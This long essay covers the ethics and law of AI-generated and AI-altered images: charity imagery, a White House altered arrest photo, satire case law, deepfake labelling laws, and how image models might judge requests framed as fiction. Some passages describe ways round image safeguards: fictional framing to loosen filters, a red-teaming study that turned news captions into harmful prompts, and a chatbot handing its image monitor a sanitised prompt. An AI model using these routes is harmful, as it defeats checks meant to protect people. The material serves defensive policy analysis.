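In July 2025 most humanitarian organisations were reluctant to use AI images in public, according to Alternatives Humanitaires (2025). By October, some organisations' use of them had become controversial. Alenichev told the Guardian that organisations were considering synthetic pictures "because it's cheap and you don't need to bother with consent and everything". *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) called such images "poverty porn 2.0". The stock-picture website Freepik was selling many of them. Its chief executive, Joaquín Abela, responded that customers wanted them and that the platform was not responsible.

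A generated picture of a starving child doesn't violate a real child's privacy, so critics object mostly to how such pictures portray the communities they are supposed to represent. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* argues that the pictures spread racial and colonial stereotypes even though they show no real person, and that protecting privacy doesn't justify them. Charities produced many stereotyped photographs before they had image models, but a photographer who visits a village may be more likely to find something the charity didn't expect than someone typing a prompt in a distant office.

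Some charities also make a reasonable case for generated images, saying they spare survivors from having to relive abuse in front of a camera. Hann, whose employer has chosen not to use AI images, accepts that small organisations in poorer countries may be unable to pay a photographer, and that images of hardship can raise more money for people who need it.

The University of East Anglia published a study in March 2026 of 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations. Nearly 70% of the images imitated photographs, and 85% were properly labelled as AI-generated. Labelling did not prevent a backlash. Of more than 400 public comments the researchers analysed, 141 were about authenticity and the ethics of AI, 122 criticised the technical quality, and only 80 engaged with the humanitarian cause. People who comment may not be typical of people who donate, and comments under ordinary charity photographs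 may also go off topic, so the figures don't measure how much support the charities lost. But they suggest that AI images can distract viewers from the cause even when a label keeps them from being deceived.

Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026), a summary of the study for British charities, advises them to avoid photorealism because audiences tend to respond better to clearly stylised images. Two large health organisations have adopted similar rules. WHO (2026) tells its staff not to use AI to make or alter realistic images of people, places or situations, but allows labelled, non-realistic AI images. Barollier (2026) writes in *Real stories deserve real images* that Gavi, the vaccine alliance, will never use AI to depict real people, communities or settings, though it allows abstract illustration.

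### Blurred faces and added tears

Software can also edit a photograph that was good evidence. If an editor blurs a girl's face in a picture of a police raid, viewers can see that something has been hidden, and the rest of the photograph still shows what happened. Replacing her face with a generated one would hide her identity just as well, but the photograph would then show a person who was never at the raid and who might look like somebody real.

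The White House used the second kind of edit in January 2026. Federal agents had arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a Minnesota church. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. About half an hour later, the White House posted what seemed to be the same photograph, except that she was sobbing, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, thought it had probably been altered with AI. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* noted that the picture had no watermark or other sign of editing. Google's detection tool returned conflicting results when The Intercept (2026) used it to check the picture.

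A White House spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, defended the post by writing "the memes will continue". Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, quotes David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, who thought the word "meme" was an attempt to pass the picture off as a joke, like the cartoons the administration had posted before. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant, said that people who spend their lives online would recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents might not. He thereby conceded that some viewers would believe the picture. Whether the joke defence can succeed depends on the rules for satire, but news value can't justify the picture. The arrest was news, but the edit misrepresented how Levy Armstrong behaved during it, which the original photograph had shown. Her lawyer called the picture a huge insult and said it could prejudice potential jurors. Levy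 Armstrong answered it with her own evidence, a video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026).

The altered picture gained a different kind of news value once it was public, as evidence of what the White House had posted. CBS News printed it next to the original for that reason. But journalists who report on a fake need a copy of that fake, not a new one from an image model.

### A fake photograph of a real massacre

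An activist might know that soldiers killed forty villagers, have no photograph of it, and generate one. She can say that the picture supports a true belief, unlike the pictures of invented massacres that people usually worry about. If nobody ever found out it was generated, some viewers might learn of a real crime they would otherwise have ignored.

But they would believe it for a bad reason, and someone may show that the photograph is fake. The army could then present the whole massacre as an invention, and survivors would have to overcome that suspicion as well as the army's denials. People doubted the authentic photograph of graves in Minab even without a known forgery to make them suspicious. The activist would do better to publish the survivors' statements with a drawing.

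Newsrooms also judge a picture by whether it is authentic, not just by whether the story is true. Under rules that the Associated Press, a news agency, published in August 2023, its staff may not use generative AI to add anything to a photograph or remove anything from it. The agency also avoids distributing generated images that it suspects depict reality falsely. It revised its AI guidelines in July 2026, but the changes listed in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) concern tasks such as research and translation, not pictures.

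The BBC's *Guidance* on images is more flexible. It allows programme makers to use AI to create or enhance scenes if the result doesn't distort the meaning of events, change the impact of genuine material or seriously mislead the audience. Images of a real event should reflect it accurately. In advice updated in May 2026, the BBC also commits to being open about where it uses AI. A documentary maker could probably reconstruct a refugee's journey under the BBC's rules. The fake massacre and Levy Armstrong's tears would break both organisations' rules.

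### What a model can check

An image model can't investigate whether a massacre took place, but it can look for some of the features that decide these cases, such as a real event named in the prompt. A request for riot police dragging a protester through Bogotá on 28 April 2021 refers to a particular day when real people may have suffered exactly that. An event from last week may be missing from the model's training data, so the provider should let the model search the news or have it treat any recent date combined with a real place as a warning.

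A named event matters much less if the user wants a watercolour, so the model should also check for a photographic style, including requests for phone footage, security cameras or a press photographer's lens. If a request both names an event and asks for a photographic style, the model has good reason to offer a drawing instead. This takes little away from the user's illustration, because a photographic style mainly makes an image of a recent event look like proof. A director planning a drama about a real massacre loses more, but a storyboard can usually work without passing for a press photograph. Events from before the invention of photography don't need this caution, since nobody would mistake a photorealistic version of Goya's executions, for example, for a record of 1808.

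When a user uploads a news photograph, the model has to check what the edit would change. It can crop the picture or blur a face, but it should refuse to change what people are doing or appear to feel, or to add weapons or wounds. It can allow more changes to private photographs, such as making an aunt smile in a wedding picture. News photographs often come with an agency credit or a caption, and the model may recognise a famous one, but it could easily mistake a cropped screenshot of a new one for a private snapshot.

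The last feature is a visible sign that the image is a reconstruction. The sign should be part of the picture, such as obvious brushwork or large lettering across the scene, because people copy images without their captions. Lettering near the edge is easy to crop out. Brushwork is harder to remove, although another model could make the painting look like a photograph.

These checks only apply to people who use a model that has them. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had a language model rewrite ordinary news captions as violent prompts. They found that open-weight image models with their external filters switched off produced harmful pictures for 89.2% of the gore prompts. If a user adds "Bogotá" to the caption after generating the image, only the editors and platforms that handle the finished post have a chance of catching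 it.

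## Satire and the risk of being taken as fact

When the White House called its picture of a weeping Nekima Levy Armstrong a meme, it relied on the idea that a joke deceives nobody. That is true of many jokes, such as a cartoon that shows a senator as a pig. But some jokes look like news, and an image model can make almost any joke look like a photograph.

Satire, parody and deception differ in their targets and in what the maker wants viewers to believe. A satirist ridicules a person, an institution or a habit, and wants viewers to realise that the scene is invented and to think less of the target. A parodist imitates a familiar work or style, such as an advertisement, to mock the original or somebody else, and the joke works only if viewers recognise the imitation. Someone who makes a deceptive picture may attack the same politician a satirist would, but also takes advantage of viewers by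 trying to make them believe that the scene happened.

A picture made with good intentions can still deceive people. The Babylon Bee, an American satirical news website, imitates real reporting so closely that readers have mistaken its articles for news and fact-checkers have checked them, according to the federal district court in Hawaii in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). Some of its invented headlines later became real ones. A campaign could also post a fake that its supporters find funny but other voters believe. Courts have therefore paid more attention to what a reasonable viewer would believe than to what the maker meant.

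### Jerry Falwell and the Campari advertisement

In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement for the liqueur Campari. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning the first time they drank Campari. *Hustler*'s version showed a picture of the minister Jerry Falwell and had him recall a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody, not to be taken seriously.

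Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reader could reasonably take the page as factual, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure can't recover damages for distress over such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher either knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

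Falwell had argued that this parody was too outrageous to deserve the same protection as political cartoons. The justices agreed that it was inferior to those cartoons, but doubted that anyone could state a principle separating the two. A rule against outrageous jokes would let jurors punish whatever offended their tastes. The magazine's intent to hurt Falwell didn't help his case, because cartoonists often mean to hurt. The justices cited Thomas Nast's long campaign in *Harper's Weekly* against "Boss" Tweed and his corrupt associates in New York.

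The ruling protects jokes that nobody would believe. It offers a satirist little protection when viewers do believe the joke, since the Court, in the same opinion, called false statements of fact "particularly valueless". The jurors saw a printed interview containing an absurd story. The parody also suggested that Falwell preached only when drunk, and the jurors might have reached a different verdict on libel if they had seen a photorealistic picture of him swaying in the pulpit with a bottle.

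### Otto Mühl's painting

In 1998 the Secession, an artists' gallery in Vienna, exhibited Otto Mühl's painting *Apocalypse*, which showed 34 people, including Mother Teresa, an Austrian cardinal and the far-right politician Jörg Haider, in sexual positions. Mühl painted the naked bodies but used enlarged newspaper photographs for the heads, some with black bars over the eyes. One of the people shown, Mr Meischberger, a member of parliament from Haider's party, sued after a visitor covered his painted body with red paint. An Austrian appeal court banned the association that runs the gallery from exhibiting the picture again.

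The European Court of Human Rights held by four votes to three, in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), that the ban violated freedom of expression. The bodies Mühl painted were so unrealistic and exaggerated that no Austrian court had thought the painting even suggested reality. The majority called it a caricature and said that courts must examine any interference with satire with particular care. The judgment doesn't protect every sexual caricature of a politician, because the majority also relied on facts peculiar to the case. Haider's party had strongly criticised Mühl's work, so the painting could count as a counter-attack. Meischberger was a minor figure in a crowd, the red paint already hid his body, and the ban had no limit in time or place.

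Judge Loucaides, who dissented, found no criticism in the painting and wrote that an image isn't satirical if the observer can't detect any. He was right to look at the effect on the observer, but his conclusion would make protection depend on whether a judge recognizes the satire, which is close to the test of taste the American justices had rejected.

Judges Spielmann and Jebens had a better objection. They accepted that the picture was an unrealistic caricature, but thought it attacked Meischberger's dignity and misused his photograph. An obviously false picture can still humiliate someone. The two judges quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt, who argues that a magazine shouldn't escape liability for a computerised nude image of a celebrity by calling it a parody. He is surely right about realistic images, and neither humour nor the subject's fame excuses a sexual deepfake. His argument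 is less convincing for Mühl's grotesque bodies, which neither showed nor appeared to show how Meischberger looked undressed.

### Ron Sommer's face

Two years after Mühl's exhibition, the German business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* published a much milder picture that caused more difficulty. The picture illustrated an article about Deutsche Telekom's problems and showed a man in a suit sitting unconcerned on a huge, crumbling magenta "T", the company's symbol. DW's *German Court Limits Photo Manipulation* (2005) identifies him as Ron Sommer, who ran the company at the time. The picture combined Sommer's head with someone else's body.

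Sommer complained that the magazine had made his face longer, his cheeks and chin fleshier and his skin paler, and had set his head too low on his shoulders. The magazine admitted only to stretching the head by 5% for technical reasons. Germany's highest civil court sided with the magazine because any reader could see that the picture was a montage and wouldn't expect full realism from it. The court said a satire should be judged as a whole, without examining its parts separately.

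The Federal Constitutional Court, in *BVerfG 1 BvR 240/04* (2005), disagreed. It reasoned that a photograph conveys information without words, since viewers assume that the person really looks like that. Viewers can usually see the distortion in a caricature, but this head appeared to be an ordinary photograph, and the obviously invented "T" gave readers no reason to doubt the face. If the magazine had altered the face, readers would form a false belief about Sommer that they couldn't recognise as part of the joke. The Court held that freedom of opinion doesn't protect such false information, even if the alteration was well meant or flattering.

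Otherwise, as Sommer had argued, a publisher could freely alter anyone's face by putting it in a funny picture. The Court did not say he had a right to appear only as he wished to be seen, nor did it decide whether the magazine had wronged him, because the lower courts hadn't established how much it had changed his face or whether readers could tell. The Court allowed that a change might be too trivial to matter if viewers could detect it only by carefully comparing the picture with the original. Its reasoning therefore applies mainly to changes that viewers accept as natural but that affect what they think of the person, such as a sneer or a sickly complexion.

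This is more consistent with the judgment on Mühl than the outcomes suggest. Mühl also put photographed heads on other bodies, but nobody suggested that he had secretly altered the faces. The unreal parts were painted, and viewers could see that. The picture of Meischberger was far more offensive than the one of Sommer, but it misled nobody about his face.

### Photorealistic satire from a model

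An image model asked to show a living executive sitting on a crumbling "T" can generate the face and the "T" together in the same photographic style, without pasting in a photograph. The face may come out heavier or more tired than the real one, even if the user never asked for that. Under the German Court's reasoning, satire excuses the absurd seat but not the changes to the face, because the face still appears to show how he looks.

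A defender of the model could revive the civil court's argument, which may be stronger now than it was in 2005. People who know that a picture is AI-generated have little reason to trust any detail of it, including the face. But the argument doesn't cover viewers who don't know, and a viewer who notices that the "T" is fake may assume that somebody added it to a real photograph. Nobody in the Sommer case tested what readers believed, so we can only guess how often this happens.

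The model can keep satire from being taken as fact by making the exaggeration obvious. A drawing of an executive with an enormous chin doesn't imply that his real chin is that size. If the user uploads a picture and wants a photographic style, the model should leave the face unchanged and put the joke in the surroundings. The worst choice is a small, believable change that makes the person look worse. Users who want one often have to say so in the prompt, for example by asking the model to make a politician look slightly drunk but keep it natural. The tears in the White House's picture were this kind of change, since nothing in the picture revealed the alteration.

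Accidental errors are harder to prevent. The German Court's allowance for trivial changes seems reasonable, because a jaw that is slightly too wide rarely affects anyone's opinion of a politician. But if the model accidentally makes her look ill, the provider should treat the result like a requested alteration, because viewers will draw the same conclusion from either.

### American laws on political deepfakes

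Several American states have tried to protect elections by requiring labels on realistic fakes of candidates. Satirists have won all three completed rulings below, though the Montana ruling is preliminary.

| Law | What it covers | Label it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election | A disclaimer, even on satire and parody | Struck down on 29 August 2025 |
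| Hawaii Act 191 | Election advertisements showing invented speech or conduct that a reasonable viewer would believe | A disclaimer at least as large as any other text in the picture | Struck down on 30 January 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 | AI content that misrepresents a candidate in a negative advertisement | A disclaimer | Blocked for the plaintiffs only, on 16 September 2026 |
| New Mexico HB 182 | Political advertisements with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, video or sound | A prominent disclaimer that AI made or altered the content | Challenge filed in August 2026, undecided |

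Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", was one of the Californian plaintiffs. In July 2024 he published a mock campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. He had labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so, as the Associated Press reported. Under California's law, anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages. The state argued that the law was fair to satirists because it exempted labelled parody and covered only content that looked like an authentic record.

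In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law, to a California law. The test requires a restriction to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting free and fair elections, but found the law too restrictive and too vague. He also objected that it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that helped one. The state compared the law to the rules on defamation and fraud, but the law covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, even if nobody had relied on the fake or been injured. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that he thought the law both censored speech and compelled it.

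Hawaii's law was narrower in that it applied only to advertisements, but it ran from February of each election year until the vote and added criminal penalties. According to The Federalist (2026), a first violation could bring a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail, and a second up to a year. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Judge Shanlyn Park found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, since it exempted broadcasters, among others. She also wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". As written, the law didn't cover satire that a reasonable viewer would recognize, but this gave the Bee little reassurance because readers had already mistaken its articles for news.

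The law largely exempted developers of the technology used to make fakes, so image models could still produce the pictures it banned people from spreading.

A Montana political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with altered photographs of candidates. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* (2026) says the alterations included pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's commissioner of political practices began investigating. The committee's lawyers at HLLI (2026), which also took part in the California case, say the commissioner later conceded that the flyers were protected satire. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that he promised to dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters let the case continue because the plaintiffs still had reason to fear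 enforcement. Her reasoning was close to Mendez's. She found that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but hadn't tailored the law narrowly enough. Her order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

The New Mexico case concerns a joke travel advertisement in which an AI-generated David Thomson, a state supreme court justice who was on the November ballot, rules against "any other amendment that lets people do things". According to The Piñon Post's *Babylon Bee says NM law 'spoils the joke'* (2026), the Bee argues that a compulsory label changes the content of its satire. Its chief executive says the site will publish such jokes without the label.

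These rulings would probably still let a state punish someone who knowingly spread a fake that voters relied on and that did provable damage, since that is much closer to defamation or fraud. The rulings restrain only governments, so a provider may refuse pictures that a state can't ban. But it would be wise to avoid the bias that troubled Mendez, because a provider that refused only unflattering fakes would shield politicians from mockery while letting their campaigns make realistic pictures of rescues that never happened.

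### The lighter duty in Europe

The European Union has kept compulsory labels but made them less intrusive for satire. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of its AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The rule therefore doesn't apply to cartoons or to pictures people make in a purely personal capacity.

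If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, its maker still has to disclose that it contains generated content, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A television comedy could presumably do this in its opening titles rather than on the image itself. Hawaii's rule required a disclaimer in letters as large as the biggest text in the picture, which could make it as prominent as the joke.

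The word "evidently" matters most. A realistic picture of a minister accepting a bribe doesn't qualify for the lighter duty just because its maker meant it as satire. It is sensible to give the makers of plainly satirical work more freedom, because their audiences need the label least. But the Act's test applies to the work that contains the deepfake, and people don't always share all of it. A ten-second clip from the comedy may reach viewers without the titles, the studio audience or anything else that made the satire evident.

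### Cropping the caption

Before releasing a satirical picture, a model can check whether someone who doesn't follow politics closely would see that the scene is invented even if the picture had no caption, headline, account name or small label near the edge. If they would, recognizing the satire doesn't depend on anything a careless or malicious user could easily remove.

One of the Hawaii plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to publish several satirical pictures of Governor Josh Green, and this test gives different results for them. One would show Donald Trump endorsing Green for re-election. Someone who knows that the two men belong to rival parties might laugh, but in a photographic style the picture shows nothing impossible, and without its caption it is false news of an endorsement. Another would show Green holding a sign that reads "Free speech is cancelled". The joke is written on the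 sign, so it is lost only if somebody crops the sign out, which leaves a fairly harmless picture of a governor. In a third, his sign reads "Satire and parody require labels". That is close to what the state's law said, so some viewers might take the picture for an odd but genuine publicity photograph.

Mühl's painting passes easily. The Falwell parody also passes without its small print, because the interview is still unbelievable. Without the interview too, only a minister in a liqueur advertisement would be left, and some people might believe he had endorsed the drink. The picture of Sommer fails when cropped to the head, because the altered face remains without the joke. The German Court reached a similar result by judging the head separately.

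The Montana flyers are a closer case. Any voter could see that the committee was commenting on the candidates if the pride flags looked like stickers. But if the flags blended into the photographs, voters could believe that the candidates had posed with them, and calling the flyer satire wouldn't correct that belief. HLLI is entitled to argue that the law protects both versions, but an image model has good reason to make only the first.

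The test can fail because absurdity depends on what people already expect from politicians, and some of the Bee's own headlines have come true. A model trained a year ago may classify a scene as impossible when it has since happened. It may also overestimate how quickly a hurried viewer notices the joke. Anyone can crop a ridiculous scene down to a single ordinary face, so no picture can pass under every crop. The test need only cover the crops people are likely to make when they share the picture. It also detects only deception, so a sexual caricature can pass and still humiliate the person shown.

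### When a label spoils the joke

A label would settle many of these cases if it stayed attached and did not damage the satire. The Bee's objection to compulsory labels is strongest for deadpan humour, which a label ruins because the audience has to believe something briefly before realising it is absurd. Many other jokes would suffer much less. For example, *Hustler* printed a disclaimer on the page with its Campari parody, and this did not make the parody less offensive.

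A label's wording matters as well as its size. Hawaii required a notice that the speech or conduct in the picture did not occur, which spoils a deadpan joke. New Mexico requires only a notice that AI created or altered the content. That spoils less but is less useful, because viewers can't tell whether AI invented the whole event or tidied the background. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick makes a related complaint about Europe's separate requirement that providers mark AI output. He was writing mainly about text, and he worries that a mark showing only whether somebody used AI will lead people to attack honest users. He also thinks the danger from deepfakes has been largely overhyped.

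Judges are right to be wary of making satirists explain their jokes, especially under threat of jail. But the case for labels remains strong when a realistic fake shows a candidate saying something believable, because viewers whom the satirist wants to fool for a moment may still believe it on election day. A label that spoils such a joke also prevents the deception, and it is hard to see how a satirist could preserve the joke without risking that deception.

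An image model can avoid much of this conflict by making it clear in the picture itself that the scene is invented. It could draw O'Brien's endorsement scene as a cartoon, or keep the photographic style and have Trump knight the governor with a surfboard. Neither version needs a disclaimer. O'Brien would lose the straight-faced photograph, which may have been the funniest version, but she could still put a straight-faced headline above the cartoon.

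## What a claim of fiction can and cannot justify

Anyone who sees a cartoon of Governor Green being knighted with a surfboard can tell from the image that the scene is invented. If a user instead asks for a photorealistic endorsement scene and says that it is for a comedy film, viewers see what looks like an ordinary photograph, because the user's claim appears only in the prompt.

Whether a user's stated reason is true doesn't determine whether the picture is dangerous. If someone lies about making a film to get a watercolour of two dragons fighting, the lie hurts nobody. But an honest director may ask for a convincing opioid prescription as a prop, and if the file leaks, it will fool a pharmacist as well as any other forgery.

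Fictional framing means presenting a request as being for a story, film, game or artwork, whether or not it is. Most people who do this are presumably telling the truth, but others use artistic or fictional wording to get pictures that a provider forbids, and studies have found some filters more lenient towards requests phrased this way. Some of that leniency is probably deliberate, since a filter that made no allowance for fiction would block a lot of honest work.

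### A reason that costs nothing to give

Outside image models, a claim to be making a film usually comes with some evidence. Someone renting a replica gun from a prop house may have to name the production, leave a deposit and return the gun. A user of an image model only has to type a claim that the model can't check. If the model refuses, the user can immediately give a different reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a claim of fiction can lose its value. Suppose 100,000 people ask for a certain kind of picture and 1% of them, or 1,000, are malicious. Half of the 99,000 honest users (49,500) say the picture is for a film, but only 5% of the malicious users (50) do. Someone who mentions a film then has a 50 in 49,550 chance of being malicious, or about 0.1%. That is a tenth of the rate among all users, so it would be sensible for a filter to take the claim into account.

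Malicious users now have a reason to mention a film too. If 90% of them do so, 900 malicious people make the claim alongside the same 49,500 honest ones, and the chance that someone making it is malicious rises to about 1.8%, above the 1% the provider started with. Not mentioning a film is now the better sign of honesty, because only 100 of the 49,600 people who don't mention one are malicious.

A claim of fiction multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by the share of malicious users who make the claim divided by the share of honest users who do. In the example, this factor rises from 0.1 to 1.8. If honest users also learned that mentioning a film helps, and 90% of them did it, the factor would be exactly 1 and the claim would not change the odds.

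Even if 1.8% of the people who mention a film are malicious, the claim is no reason to treat anybody as a suspect. Whether the provider should refuse depends on how much harm the picture could do. When few malicious users mention a film, there are 990 honest claims for every malicious one, and when most of them do, there are 55. If a refusal fully prevents the harm and each honest user loses about the same from being refused, the provider should refuse only when one malicious user would do more harm than those 990 or 55 people would lose in total.

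A gory battle scene is unlikely to reach even the lower figure. A fake nude of a classmate probably exceeds the higher one, since the 990 honest filmmakers lose very little without it. A user's claim that a picture is for a film therefore matters mainly between these extremes. Providers refuse sexual pictures of minors whatever the reason given.

Nobody knows the true percentages, and they would change whenever a provider changed its filter. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Even if only one in a million came from a malicious request, that would be 4,000 a week.

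### Taking the story away

A provider can avoid much of this guesswork by asking whether the finished picture would do the same harm if its script, caption, surrounding pages and the user's stated purpose were removed. If it would, the user's reason can't excuse it, even if the reason is true. This removal test resembles the cropping test for satire, but it also covers pictures that injure someone or serve as tools without deceiving the viewer.

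It is also fairly close to how OpenAI now evaluates its image models. The company has moved from checking images against a list of forbidden categories towards judging how likely an output is to cause real harm.

A battle scene is usually acceptable. Suppose a director wants a storyboard frame of several infantrymen dying under shellfire. Even if there were no film, the frame would still be a picture of invented soldiers. It may upset people, but it injures nobody and has no obvious criminal use. A photorealistic frame of a modern battle is riskier because somebody could present it as news, but they could do the same with a real photograph from an older war. The frame becomes unacceptable only if the request also names a real place and a recent date.

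The director also needs a banknote. A flat, detailed copy of both sides of a $100 bill is a design for counterfeit money, whether or not a film exists. The American rules on the size of currency illustrations don't solve this, because whoever prints an image file can choose its size. The protection has to be part of the design, such as a large mark across the front or the name of an invented country. The model could also generate the whole shot, with the note half hidden in an actor's hand. If a close-up has to show a readable serial number, the production can film a real note.

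Another user names a colleague and wants her in a comic "as a character". If she isn't famous and the user gives only her name, the model has probably never learned her face and will draw a stranger, so the drawing is unlikely to identify her unless her name appears in it. If the user uploads her photograph, people at work will recognise her whatever the character is called. Whether the picture harms her then depends on the scene, and calling her a character doesn't change that. A picture of her as a knight on a birthday card is harmless. A picture of her with her throat cut would frighten her if she found it on her desk, and a nude would wrong her. A user who only needs a murder victim for the story can accept an invented face.

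The last example is a comic panel in which a villain stands before a legible plan for a weapon. The fictional setting doesn't stop a reader from using the plan. To test how well its image models can convey this kind of content, OpenAI took questions from its tests of biological and cyber capabilities, told the models to write their reasoning and answer inside a picture, and graded the answer. Neither version of Images 2.5 reached the risk level OpenAI calls High. As a precaution, OpenAI still applies the biological safeguards meant for that level, and it blocks pictures that break its biological safety rules. It would make little sense to block instructions in a plain diagram but allow the same instructions in a comic.

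The comic would work almost as well if the writing on the wall were illegible, because readers only need to know that the villain has a plan. A legible diagram of a grandfather clock would pass the test and could stay.

### Meaning and use

A novelist could object that the removal test ignores what matters most about a picture. A drawing of a lynching might condemn the killers in a graphic novel about the American South and celebrate them on a racist website. Without the novel, the model would judge the same drawing in both cases. Censors have often similarly judged books by their worst pages, and American obscenity law requires jurors to consider a work as a whole partly to prevent that.

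A story usually changes what a picture means more than what people can do with it. Readers of a crime novel understand from a forged prescription that a character is a forger, but a pharmacist who receives a copy could still take it for a real one. Likewise, a comic's plot doesn't make a real colleague's face less recognisable or a set of instructions harder to follow.

This reply fails for harms that depend on the attitude a picture conveys. Suppose a film follows a boy who joins a violent movement, and the director needs the recruiting poster that attracts him. The poster has to be persuasive, or the audience won't understand why he joins. Without the film it is a persuasive recruiting poster, so the test correctly identifies a risk. But refusing every such poster would make it harder to produce films that warn against these movements.

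The model can include some of the film's meaning in the picture itself. It can invent the movement and its symbol, so that viewers have no real group to join, or show the poster in the background of a scene while the boy's sister tears it down. The drawing of the lynching needs less caution if it shows the killing as a horror and the victim is invented. Someone who saw it outside the novel might be distressed or unsure what the artist meant, but it would make a poor recruiting tool. The user's explanation that it illustrates a novel is a good enough reason to draw it.

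The removal test should therefore be decisive when the harm comes from a usable object, a set of instructions or a real person's likeness. When the harm comes from an attitude, the test should be one of several considerations, and the story should count for more.

### When the reason makes no difference

A provider can also decide in advance to refuse certain requests whatever the user's reason. OpenAI did this for past mass attacks on 30 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that the chatbot will tell all users less about these attacks and the attackers, even if a web search would turn up the same facts. It won't reconstruct an attack, including the choice of weapons and where they came from, or compare in detail how much damage different attacks did. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking".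 People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and their communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

OpenAI announced the rule for ChatGPT generally, but the same request could be for a picture. A user might ask for a floor plan of a real school with the gunman's route marked on it and say it is for a documentary. The plan would help somebody preparing an attack just as much if no documentary existed, so it fails the removal test, which a drawing of parents waiting outside the school would pass.

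Under the rule, historians and crime novelists who have good reasons to reconstruct attacks will have to find the details elsewhere. A determined attacker presumably could too, which weakens the case for the rule somewhat. The best reply is that finding scattered details takes time and skill, and a chatbot that assembles them saves an attacker both.

Ignoring users' reasons would be a bad policy for violence in general. A picture of a man with a knife standing over a body could be a book cover or a threat, and a model that ignores the purpose has to refuse both or allow both. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) notes that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts as well as dangerous ones, and that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise the difference. The October rule removes only one narrow subject from that judgement.

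### Weighing the reason with the conversation

Such judgement is easier with more context. OpenAI gives guidance on context in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection called "consider context carefully", which explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because more capable models need to understand intentions and values as well as specific instructions.

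In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts. In his summary of the guidance, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without generalising too far, overriding the details of the request or giving away private information. A user who spent last week on a horror comic may want an ordinary picture of a birthday cake today.

This guidance is mainly about serving users rather than catching liars. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That passage is about paternalism, but a model that assumed every filmmaker was lying would make a similar mistake.

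Context can still help a model judge a claim of fiction, though it is better at exposing a bad purpose than at proving a good one. Someone who has discussed camera angles and costumes for an hour is more likely to be making a film than someone who just types "for a film", because the discussion takes more effort to fake, but a patient liar can still fake it. Hardly anybody pretends to have a bad purpose. If a user complains that a colleague has rejected him, says he wants to scare her, and then asks for a picture of her as a murder victim in his comic, the model should give more weight to his stated wish to scare her than to his claim that the picture is for a comic.

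Even strong evidence that a user is honest can't justify every request under the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A believable account of a war film could reasonably change a default about blood, but it shouldn't change a firm limit, which exists for cases where being wrong about one user would do too much harm.

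Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Requests framed as fiction are often difficult because the conversation may suggest an honest artist while the picture would be useful to a forger. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

OpenAI trained the monitor in its image system to reason about the intent behind a prompt. The monitor checks all the text and pictures that the image tool receives, but that may be much less than the user told ChatGPT. If the chatbot has received an hour of planning but passes on one sentence about a bleeding soldier, the monitor has to judge that sentence alone. The chatbot can also turn an openly hostile request into a neutral description. A provider that wants context to count therefore has to pass it to every check.

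### Checking who is asking

Verification makes a claim harder to fake. In the example with 100,000 users, suppose that 20% of the honest ones but only 1% of the malicious ones could prove that they work in film. Then 19,800 honest users and 10 malicious ones would pass, so about 0.05% of those who passed would be malicious. Verification should also stay useful for longer than a typed claim, because knowing that the check exists doesn't help anyone pass it.

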